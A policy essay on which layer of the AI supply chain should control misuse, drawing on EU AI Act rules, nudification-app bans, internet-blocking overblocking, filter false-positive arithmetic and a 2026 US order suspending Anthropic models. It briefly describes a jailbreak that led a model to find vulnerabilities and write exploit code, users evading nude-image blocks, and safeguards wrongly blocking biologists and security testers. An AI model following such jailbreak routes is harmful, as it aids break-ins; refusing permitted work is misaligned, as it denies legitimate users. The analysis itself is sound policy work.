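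Hosting a model on another company's cloud can have a similar effect. Most Amazon Bedrock customers can't join Anthropic's programme because Bedrock doesn't support human review. On Google's Agent Platform, customers who want to join must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Customers who don't need the looser safeguards have less reason to share their data. If the testing firm used an ordinary model on a cloud that kept no prompts, the firm might have the only record of who asked for the attack on the hospital.

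## What can deployers do that the layers below them cannot?

The maker of a security-testing product can ask users to prove that they control a server, and neither the cloud company nor the model provider normally sees that proof. This advantage is the core of a general argument for making deployers responsible for misuse controls:

1. Whether a model's output causes harm depends on how someone uses it.
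2. The deployer can see how people use it, because they do so in the deployer's product.
3. The control therefore belongs with the deployer.

### Why use matters more than the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil in March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model often lacks the context needed to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails people a link to a malicious web page. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the reader should click the link. An honest manager could send the same words. The danger is in the web page, which the fraudster need not show the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

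Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false ones did. They compare a model that nobody can misuse to "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as the roads and weather a self-driving car will meet, as *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains. Work on the most advanced AI models, however, typically looks at dangers that don't depend on a particular application.

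Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark made a related argument about computer networks in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). When a program copies a file from one computer to another, the network can check every packet, but a faulty disk or memory chip at either end can also damage the file, so the receiving computer has to check the whole file anyway. Programmers at MIT had trusted a network that checked data on each link. A faulty machine between the links swapped pairs of bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied, and corrupted an operating system's source code. The owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts. Saltzer and his colleagues concluded that only the programs at the two ends can check a transfer completely, and that partial checks along the way are worthwhile mainly for speed.

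For AI, this suggests that deployers should decide whether a security test is authorised, because only they can gather all the evidence, and that filters in the model are a useful extra. But the comparison is seriously flawed, because the owners of both computers want a perfect copy of the file, whereas in a break-in the control has to stop the user. The deployer may have little interest in stopping a paying customer.

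### Ransomware from a travel assistant

The first step of the argument doesn't hold for every kind of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so they want models to refuse to make them. They first said the same about intimate images made without consent, but corrected this because a model can't determine whether the person shown has agreed. They still think developers can reasonably block all nude images, since this prevents far less lawful use than blocking all emails would. So even when harm depends on context, the model may be a sensible place for a control. Cullen O'Keefe similarly argues in his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), that some measures belong in the model and others in the product, and that blanket rules don't help.

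A working exploit falls somewhere between an email and an abuse image. The hospital's tester needs one, but almost nobody using a travel-booking assistant does, so few users lose anything when most products refuse to write exploits. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos Preview show that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 view of automated searches for software flaws is out of date. They judged that open-weight models added little risk there.

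The second step, that the deployer can see how the model is being used, holds for the testing product but not for the phishing email. The maker of an email-writing tool sees the same harmless text as the model provider and is no better able to see the linked page. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences where attackers use the output, such as the scanner that checks the recipient's email. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because an analyst can judge an account with hundreds of requests more easily than a model can judge a single request. Neither job is specific to deployers, so their essay supports the first step much better than the third.

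General-purpose models cause a further problem, because a user can ask for almost anything in almost any product. If a criminal asks the travel assistant for ransomware, the travel firm can tell that the request has nothing to do with flights, and it could limit the assistant to travel. A firm that sells a coding assistant can't rule out the request so easily, because ransomware is code and many legitimate programs encrypt files. A user can also spread a plan over ten products, so that each deployer sees only part of it. Only a model provider that serves all ten might be able to piece the plan together.

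The third step assumes that the firm with the best view can also act cheaply and will want to. Few travel firms employ anyone who can recognise ransomware, let alone build a filter for it. The case for placing controls with deployers is strongest when a use is lawful only with permission and the product can check for that permission, as with security testing.

### Checks that fit the product

Proof of control over the hospital's web address is stronger evidence than anything in the prompt, but a thief who has already broken into the hospital's public website could place the secret file there, pass the check and use the product to get further in. The testing firm could reduce this risk by also writing to the hospital's published security contact and waiting for a reply. That would also help honest contractors who can't change the hospital's website. A model provider could make the same enquiry,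 but it would need a different enquiry for each kind of product it serves.

The deployer also decides what the model can do once a test begins. It can restrict the product to the address the user has verified, prevent it from deleting anything, and stop it once it has shown that someone could reach the patient records, before it copies them. A thief who gets through the first check then gains much less. A model provider can refuse to write a command, but it normally has no control over the software that carries the command out.

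For the riskiest steps, the firm can require approval from a named person at the hospital. This works best if approval requests are rare and include an explanation of what the product is about to do. Someone who has to approve a hundred harmless steps a day will probably approve a dangerous one too.

Many deployers already know things about their users that a model provider would have to guess. Financial law requires a bank to identify its customers, a firm that sells software to doctors can check the medical register, and a school can tell a software company which class a pupil is in. A consumer app has no such institution to supply this information, so it has to ask users their age or estimate it, and children can lie.

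A deployer can also make it easier for victims to complain. The hospital wouldn't know which model was behind an attack, but the testing firm could label its traffic with its name and a contact address. Hospital staff who noticed an unexpected test could then ask the firm to stop it, and the firm could suspend one user without cutting off its other customers.

### Thousands of firms, and some that don't want to look

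A regulator can meet the three largest cloud companies in one afternoon, but there are thousands of deployers, and many are small. If 99 out of 100 testing products require proof of permission, a thief can use the one that doesn't. The firm that sells it may also gain honest customers who are in a hurry, which gives it the same conflict of interest that telephone companies have when they vet robocallers.

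Evidence on how many deployers have adequate safeguards is scarce. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant's article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes organisations that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring. Many treat their legal duties as "the vendor's job" and can't show how they monitor the system. These organisations are one consultant's clients, so they may be less prepared than most or, since they sought advice, better prepared. Still, the article suggests that deployers may assume someone further up the supply chain has dealt with safety.

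Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, shows that knowledge isn't enough either. The company ran both the models and the product, so it could have acted at either layer, and it could see conversations that went on for months. The service allowed teenage users, including Sewell Setzer, who was 14. His mother sued after his suicide, and other families also sued. In December 2024 the company announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. In October 2025, a year after Setzer's mother sued, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s and introduce stronger age checks.

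A deployer with good information can still act late and then too broadly. The company could have taken those steps earlier. A companion service does better when people return often and talk for longer, so limits on its most devoted young users cost it business. Its final measure ended open-ended chats for every teenager, including those who had come to no harm.

Some deployers have no wish to prevent misuse because it's what they sell. "Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude image. Euronews (2026) reports over 705 million total downloads of deepfake pornography apps. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that users of nudification apps can get the first few images free with just an email address and a portrait of someone who never consented.

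### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

Under the Act, the product maker is a provider and the professional user is the deployer. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, education and credit. The example in the table is a product that ranks job applicants.

| Role in the Act | Who has it | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Company that supplies the model | Document the model and inform product makers; for the most powerful models, assess and reduce systemic risks | Already in effect |
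| Provider of a high-risk system | Firm that builds the hiring product | Manage risks, show that the product meets the Act's requirements, supply instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Employer that uses the product | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor it | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the model provider's duty to inform other firms. This duty matters because a product maker can't manage weaknesses it doesn't know about. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, if the employer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the authorities.

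An employer that turns a general chatbot into a system for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the heavier duties of that role. The European Commission's *Article 25* page shows that the chatbot's original provider must then help by providing documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. But it owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. A single sentence in the original provider's terms could therefore leave the employer without the information while it still has the duties.

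*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) defends a similar division, in which those who design and train models have safety duties and those who adapt or deploy them are responsible for particular uses. The principle is sensible, but CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) finds that real supply chains are far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. One firm may fine-tune a model, another host it and a third build the product, and each may know something the others need.

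The division also gives the hospital little protection. Security testing isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the testing firm would probably not owe the duties in the table's second row. The Act's main protection against the break-in would come from the model provider, if its model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. For this kind of misuse, the Act puts more responsibility on the model provider than on the testing firm, which could check for permission.

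The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed even the existing high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The amendment also weakened companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

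Other duties went ahead on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must now tell users that they are talking to AI, and deepfakes must be labelled, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that systems already on the market got extra time to mark the content they generate. A label does little for someone whose face appears in a fake nude image, because the image harms them even if viewers know it's fake.

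### Whom the nudification ban reaches

The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

Product makers break the ban if their system is meant to produce such material. They also break it if the material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes and the maker lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second condition extends the ban to general image generators and chatbots, such as Elon Musk's Grok, which people had used to produce such material on a huge scale.

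The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. They don't expect the safeguards to be perfect, but a company must respond when it learns that users have found a way around them. Köver points out that users can still get past the blocks OpenAI and Google place on requests for nude images of people.

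A product meant to produce intimate images can remain legal if it reliably collects and demonstrates the consent of the person shown. A model can't determine consent from a photograph, but the deployer can build the product to require evidence of it, much as a security tester can be required to prove control of a server.

Professional users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that makes ordinary posters with a badly protected image generator doesn't break it, even if the generator's maker does. The Act's duties for deployers don't apply to purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home falls outside this ban, though criminal law may still apply.

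Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that open-source systems aren't exempt. According to Köver, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model counts as the maker of a new system and is responsible for it. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding the original developers liable for every misuse by others would cripple open research and help the largest companies. The rule avoids holding them liable in this way, but it leaves regulators to find the person who changed the model. A company that only rents out processors isn't covered, because it neither puts the system on the market nor uses it.

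The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which should worry a large AI company, but an anonymous website may never pay it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It classed 50 members, 46 of them women, as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. This broad category includes eight members who had manipulated images of themselves online at the time and 22 who appeared on pages that put their portrait or biography beside links to nudification tools. Most of the harm the audit found was on small, often offshore sites.

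National authorities have to pursue most of those small product makers. Köver reports that Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received just over 40 new staff positions for all its AI Act work. The Commission's AI Office mainly handles products whose maker also developed the model, along with AI built into the largest platforms.

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also announced that it was using a different law, the Digital Services Act, to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta as distributors of the apps (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). App stores are often the main way people reach these apps, so they can be a chokepoint even though no AI request passes through them. Shultz and colleagues would also require payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

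A dishonest security-testing firm would pose the same problem. It could advertise to thieves, ask for no proof of permission and ignore the hospital's complaints. A rule requiring the firm to check its users would achieve little unless the model provider, the cloud company or a payment firm was prepared to cut the firm off.

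## How much lawful use would each layer block?

Cutting off a testing firm also cuts off its honest users, but few people have tried to count these losses for AI services. The counts for internet blocking are much better, because courts and regulators have often ordered internet providers to block particular websites, and lawful websites have been blocked too.

### A community centre in Pennsylvania

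In 2002 Pennsylvania passed a law requiring internet providers to disable access to child sexual abuse images when the state's attorney general notified them. A provider could face criminal liability even if the images were on someone else's server. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal district court struck down the law after a trial that examined in detail what the providers had blocked.

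The attorney general's office sent about 470 informal notices covering some 376 web pages, and no judge reviewed them first. A provider could block a page in three ways. URL filtering stops requests for one page and affects nothing else, but no provider could do it across its whole network. It would have cost Verizon "well into seven figures". DNS filtering stops a domain name from working, which blocks every page under it. IP filtering stops all traffic to a server's numerical address. Providers already used IP filtering against spam and attacks, so it was quick and generally needed no new equipment. Comcast chose it for 125 of its 126 notices.

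Web hosts often put thousands of customers on one numerical address. Laura Blain ran the website of a community centre in rural Pennsylvania. In July 2003 she couldn't open it because her internet provider, Epix, had blocked an address that the centre shared with over 15,000 other sites. Nobody had told her, so she spent days looking for a fault at her web host. Judge DuBois found that the notices examined at trial had led providers to block roughly 1,190,000 innocent sites, and more than 500,000 others on Terra, a Spanish hosting service. Both sides accepted that the database behind most of these counts gave only a rough approximation. Even if the total were ten times too high, providers would have blocked well over 100,000 lawful sites to reach 376 pages.

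The attorney general argued that the providers had caused the overblocking by choosing crude methods. This argument has some merit. When AOL objected to blocking Terra, his office let AOL leave the service unblocked, while Verizon blocked the same host after receiving a notice about it. But providers risked prosecution for leaving an illegal page accessible and faced no comparable risk for blocking a lawful site, such as a community centre's.

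The attorney general's office also had a more precise method, which was to ask the hosting service to remove the page. It did this in over 70 cases, and the host always removed the page without affecting any other site, which it could do because the page was on its own server. The court did not consider this a complete substitute for blocking, because foreign hosts may be less willing to help.

### Football matches

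Spanish internet providers have used the same crude method since February 2025. Under a Barcelona court order, they block IP addresses linked to pirate streams during matches in LaLiga, Spain's top football league.

OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measures how many domains this blocking affected. OONI, a non-profit that tracks internet censorship, compared volunteers' connection tests in Spain with tests from Germany between January and June 2026, then worked out which of 9.2 million popular domain names depended on the blocked addresses. Providers had blocked 554,507 of them (about 6%) at some point, including sites belonging to Amnesty International, UNICEF and the Australian Senate. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected over 400,000 domains at once.

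The number of domains affected per blocked address varies widely. One blocked address at Squarespace, which hosts customers' websites, affected 18,592 domains. Cloudflare, which passes traffic between websites and their visitors, had 2,218 blocked addresses on its main network, affecting 501,305 domains, or about 226 each. Amazon mostly gives customers their own addresses, so 4,286 blocked addresses on its main network affected only 11,647 domains, fewer than three each. The providers used the same kind of block in each case, but the number of customers sharing an address differed.

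Van der Sar, in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*, notes that Cloudflare partly sponsored this research and that LaLiga disputes its method. OONI could not test every address, so its total is more likely too low than too high. But the total includes some of the pirate sites themselves, and many of the other domains may have few visitors in Spain.

The blocks have clearly harmed some people. Bustos (2026), in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*, reports that they had cut Olivier Maras, a consultant, off from his own company for 115 hours. In November they reportedly blocked the support forum of Movistar, one of the companies required to carry them out. Spain's Constitutional Court declined that month to hear a challenge, without deciding whether the blocks are lawful.

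Italy's system, Piracy Shield, lets copyright owners submit IP addresses and domain names, which internet providers must block within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator nor the provider checks them first. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues) reconstructed the blocklist up to June 2025 from a leaked copy. It found 510 lawful websites that the system was still blocking wholly or partly, and another 665 that it had affected earlier. These are minimum figures, because the researchers could classify only sites that still responded. The affected sites included those of a car mechanic and a nunnery. IP address blocks caused 508 of the 510 cases, even though providers were also blocking nearly 19,000 domain names.

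Spain's blocks hit far more sites than Italy's, but providers lift them soon after each match. Most of Italy's address blocks stayed in place, and the lawful domains they hit remained affected for about 320 days on average. Some hosting companies had reassigned blocked addresses to new customers who had nothing to do with piracy. Cloudflare has fought Italy's system in court and lost its challenge to a €14 million fine in July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. It plans to appeal.

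The more a company blocks at once, the more lawful use it blocks. In AI, closing a cloud account is like blocking a shared IP address, because all of the testing firm's customers depend on that account. Refusing one request is more like blocking a single web page.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a control that works on single requests can block a lot of lawful use if malicious requests are rare. Suppose a model provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones. The table compares these results with those of the same filter on 10,000 requests that include the same 100 malicious ones.

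| | Large pool | Small pool |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious requests caught | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Lawful requests flagged | 9,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 10,000 | 9,900 × 0.1% ≈ 10 |
| Share of flagged requests that are malicious | 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 1% | 95 ÷ 105 ≈ 90% |

In the large pool, a flag is weak evidence. If each request came from a different account, closing every flagged account would be a mistake about 99 times in 100. To flag only ten lawful requests there, the provider would have to cut the filter's error rate to one in a million. Screening a pool a thousand times smaller reduces the number of lawful requests flagged by as much as cutting the error rate by a factor of a thousand.

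The example makes two assumptions that favor the filter on the small pool. First, it puts all 100 malicious requests in that pool. If the pool is one security-testing product and 40 of the malicious requests come through other products, the filter can catch only 57. Second, it keeps the error rate at 0.1%, although lawful requests to a security-testing product look much more like attacks than most requests do. If the filter wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would stop 990 lawful requests instead of ten, which is still only about a tenth of the number stopped in the large pool.

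A provider that filtered all 10 million requests would encounter the same lawful security tests, so its 0.1% average would hide a large difference between users. Someone planning a holiday would almost never notice the filter, while a penetration tester might run into it every day.

### Who can narrow the pool?

The deployer usually starts with the smallest pool of uses to screen, because it sees only its own product. If it also requires users to prove that they control the systems they test, it can focus on the tests where that proof is missing or doubtful.

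The model provider starts with a much larger pool but can divide it. It might apply strict filters only to unverified customers who ask for security work. It can also sort requests by content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system for Anthropic's models. A linear probe, a simple test of the model's internal activity, first checks each exchange, and a more elaborate set of classifiers then examines the suspicious ones. The second stage therefore works on a smaller pool with a higher share of real misuse.

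A compute provider can tell its customers apart, but not the sessions inside the testing firm's account. It could work with a smaller pool of sessions only if the firm told it which ones were suspicious, and the firm could then stop those sessions itself.

The layer matters mainly because it determines what a company knows about its customers and their requests. If the testing firm tells a model provider which users have proved they control their targets, the provider could filter almost as precisely as the firm. A deployer that knows nothing about its users has less of an advantage over the model provider.

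### What the published error rates count

Published figures for AI misuse filters are hard to compare because companies and testers count different things. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes Anthropic's figure that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The figure comes from Anthropic's own data and counts sessions, not requests. If a session contains 20 requests and each has a 1 in 400 chance of triggering a safeguard, about 5% of sessions will be interrupted at least once. The figure also combines correct and mistaken interventions, and Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests.

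*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares systems by the share of real traffic each refused in its first week. This is also the provider's own data. Some refusals are correct, so a refusal rate isn't the same as a false-positive rate. But when misuse is as rare as in the example above, nearly all refusals are mistakes, and the refusal rate is almost equal to the false-positive rate. Measuring early helps because users who keep getting refusals may stop asking, which would lower the rate even if the filter hadn't improved.

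Outside testers can check a provider's figures by sending questions they know to be harmless. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when independent tests triggered its safeguards. That moved it from second place to 94th. The drop suggests that scientists lose much more than the average user. It is still consistent with a figure of under 5% of sessions, because most people rarely ask graduate-level science questions.

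### Blocked biologists, testers and AI researchers

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. Anthropic expected many false positives, but says that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut switches to the less capable model by about 85% in its own testing. That figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining switches are mistakes.

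The update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier could flag a similar project today as dangerous. Biologists who need more access can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program.

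Much of the overblocking of security testers is deliberate. In its guide to Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic lists penetration testing, exploit development and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) as "high-risk dual use". It describes this work as routine for security professionals but plans to block it until it can better limit access to people it trusts. A refusal to the hospital's tester would therefore count as the classifier working correctly, and a company could report a false-positive rate of zero while blocking every lawful penetration test.

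Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of requests in its low-risk category, such as scans of publicly accessible systems. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When the company brought Fable 5 back after the June 2026 shutdown of two models, it added a classifier that it said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, affecting ordinary programmers too.

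Anthropic limited the use of Fable 5 to develop frontier language models in ways AI researchers could not see, but has agreed to make those limits visible (Fortune, 2026). A spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hidden limits are worse than open refusals partly because people can't report a mistake they don't know about, as with wrongly blocked telephone calls, so the company's complaint figures will understate the number of mistakes.

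### Closing, restricting, delaying or filtering

The controls also differ in how much lawful use they block. Suppose the testing firm runs 1,000 sessions a day. The thief runs one of them, and 300 of the lawful sessions need a working exploit. The figures in the table are invented.

| Control | Who could apply it | Lawful use lost in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Close the firm's account | Compute or model provider | All 999 sessions |
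| Turn off exploit writing | Model provider or deployer | Part of 300 sessions |
| Hold each exploit for an hour's review | Model provider or deployer | An hour in each of 300 sessions |
| Filter requests, wrongly stopping 1% of lawful sessions | Model provider or deployer | About 10 sessions |
| Suspend the suspected user | Deployer | None if it has the right person |

Closing the account blocks by far the most lawful use here because the customer serves other people, and the loss grows every day until someone reverses the decision. But if the thief rents processors directly to run an open-weight model, the account may have no lawful use at all, in which case the compute provider can close it without hurting anyone else.

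Restricting a feature leaves the rest of the product working. Sending a request to a weaker model blocks even less lawful use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the performance lost.

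A delay does little harm if the work can wait, but a hospital investigating an attack in progress may not be able to wait an hour. Holding requests for review also requires reviewers. If each flagged request takes five minutes, the large pool in the earlier example would need about 840 hours of work and the small pool less than nine. One or two people at a testing firm could review the small pool in a day, while a provider would need over a hundred people working a full day to review the large one. Without enough staff, the delays would get longer until they amounted to refusals.

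### How much overblocking is worth accepting?

A filter that stops 10,000 lawful requests to catch 95 malicious ones may be worthwhile, depending on the harm it prevents. If each wrongly stopped request costs its user $20 in lost time, the total is $200,000, or about $2,100 for each malicious request caught. That is worth paying to prevent a hospital break-in that would cost millions, but not if most of the malicious requests would have led to frauds of $100 each.

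Some thieves will use another service. If only one in ten gives up, the cost rises to about $21,000 for each attack prevented. The $20 estimate is also far too low for a scientist who can't use the model for a whole project. If 1,000 of the stopped requests cost researchers $5,000 each, the total cost is about $5.2 million, or roughly $545,000 for each attack prevented. The filter might still be justified against hospital break-ins, but only if they are very costly.

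Anthropic defends its broad biology filter on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic and that, in its own assessments, Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. That is a good reason to accept many more false positives for biological weapons than for ordinary hacking. But the possibility of catastrophe could justify almost any amount of blocking unless somebody estimates how likely it is and how much the filter lowers that likelihood. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the dangerous requests that the narrower August classifier might miss, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic narrowed it too much or too little.

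Missed cases also matter less when the model adds nothing to what a criminal already has. Anthropic applies this test to software flaws. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix flaws that those models can also find. If Fable 5 refused to find the second kind, the hospital's tester would lose its help, while the thief could get the same answer from another model.

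## Who may decide what is blocked, and what process is owed?

Whether a filter is worth having if it blocks thousands of legitimate requests depends partly on how people weigh safety against access, so it matters who decides. A legislature or court, an official acting informally, and a private company can each cause a block, and each needs a different justification.

Legislatures publish their rules in advance, and courts hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals. An official who privately asks a company to drop a customer offers none of these protections, so the request is acceptable only if the company can refuse without suffering for it. A private company needs nobody's permission to refuse service, and in the United States the constitutional requirement of due process binds only governments. But the more its customers depend on it, the stronger the case that it should publish its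 rules, warn customers, explain its decisions, and have someone with no commercial stake hear complaints.

In June 2026 the US government sent one company a binding order in a private letter, without a published standard or a hearing. That procedure fits none of the descriptions above well.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports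 that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not.

Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Newton-Smith's *What the Recent Restrictions on Anthropic Mean for Organizations* (2026) reports that thousands of organisations lost access without warning or any date for its return.

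The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the jailbreak grave and said the administration imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had also tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak,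 which mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Those tests are good evidence that this jailbreak added little danger, but they don't show what else the government feared, and officials never published an assessment that would. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau (BIS), denied under questioning by a House committee that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, had done the assessment work. The center's researchers later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both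 were extremely strong.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. It had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Under Lutnick's final letter, Anthropic must look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, but did not define the conditions for doing so or promise a hearing first.

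### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without the delay of making a general rule. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in the order. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet restricted people from every country. He identified no military-intelligence use and didn't mention the jailbreak, so the order's stated ground differed from the one officials gave reporters. That makes it difficult for Anthropic to defend itself, since it could fix the jailbreak and still not have addressed the ground stated in the letter.

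The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under U.S. rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Claude never receives its parameters or source code. BIS has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

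Commerce could answer that a user can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the export rules already cover a similar situation in a way that weighs against this argument. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, with great effort, yet giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States does not count as this kind of export.

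Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The government has a better case for controlling the parameters themselves, or particular answers that would help someone build a controlled item, but neither theory clearly supports a ban on all foreign use. The House had also voted in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the existing controls already covered it.

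The first to sue was a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company. It asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Such lawsuits are difficult because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a customer has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

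### Ninety minutes and nine days

Telephone and internet companies' customers have usually had more time and more information than Anthropic had.

| | Gambling line (*Tollin*) | Belthrough, a robocall carrier | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Use of the line for illegal gambling | Suspected illegal calls that it carried | Risk of military-intelligence use, with no details |
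| Warning | Nine days after the final letter, seven years after the first | About six months | Under ninety minutes |
| Chance to answer first | Yes, before a state commission and the courts | Yes, before the FCC's final finding | No formal one; the two sides dispute what they discussed informally |
| Who lost service | The accused subscriber | The accused company and its customers | Every user, nearly all of them accused of nothing |

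The comparison is slightly unfair to Commerce, because a bookmaker's telephone line could stay open for another week without much danger, but a model that helps people break into hospitals might do great damage in that time. In an emergency, American law lets the government act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize rotten poultry from a cold-storage warehouse without first hearing the owner, because the owner could sue afterwards and the city would then have to justify the seizure.

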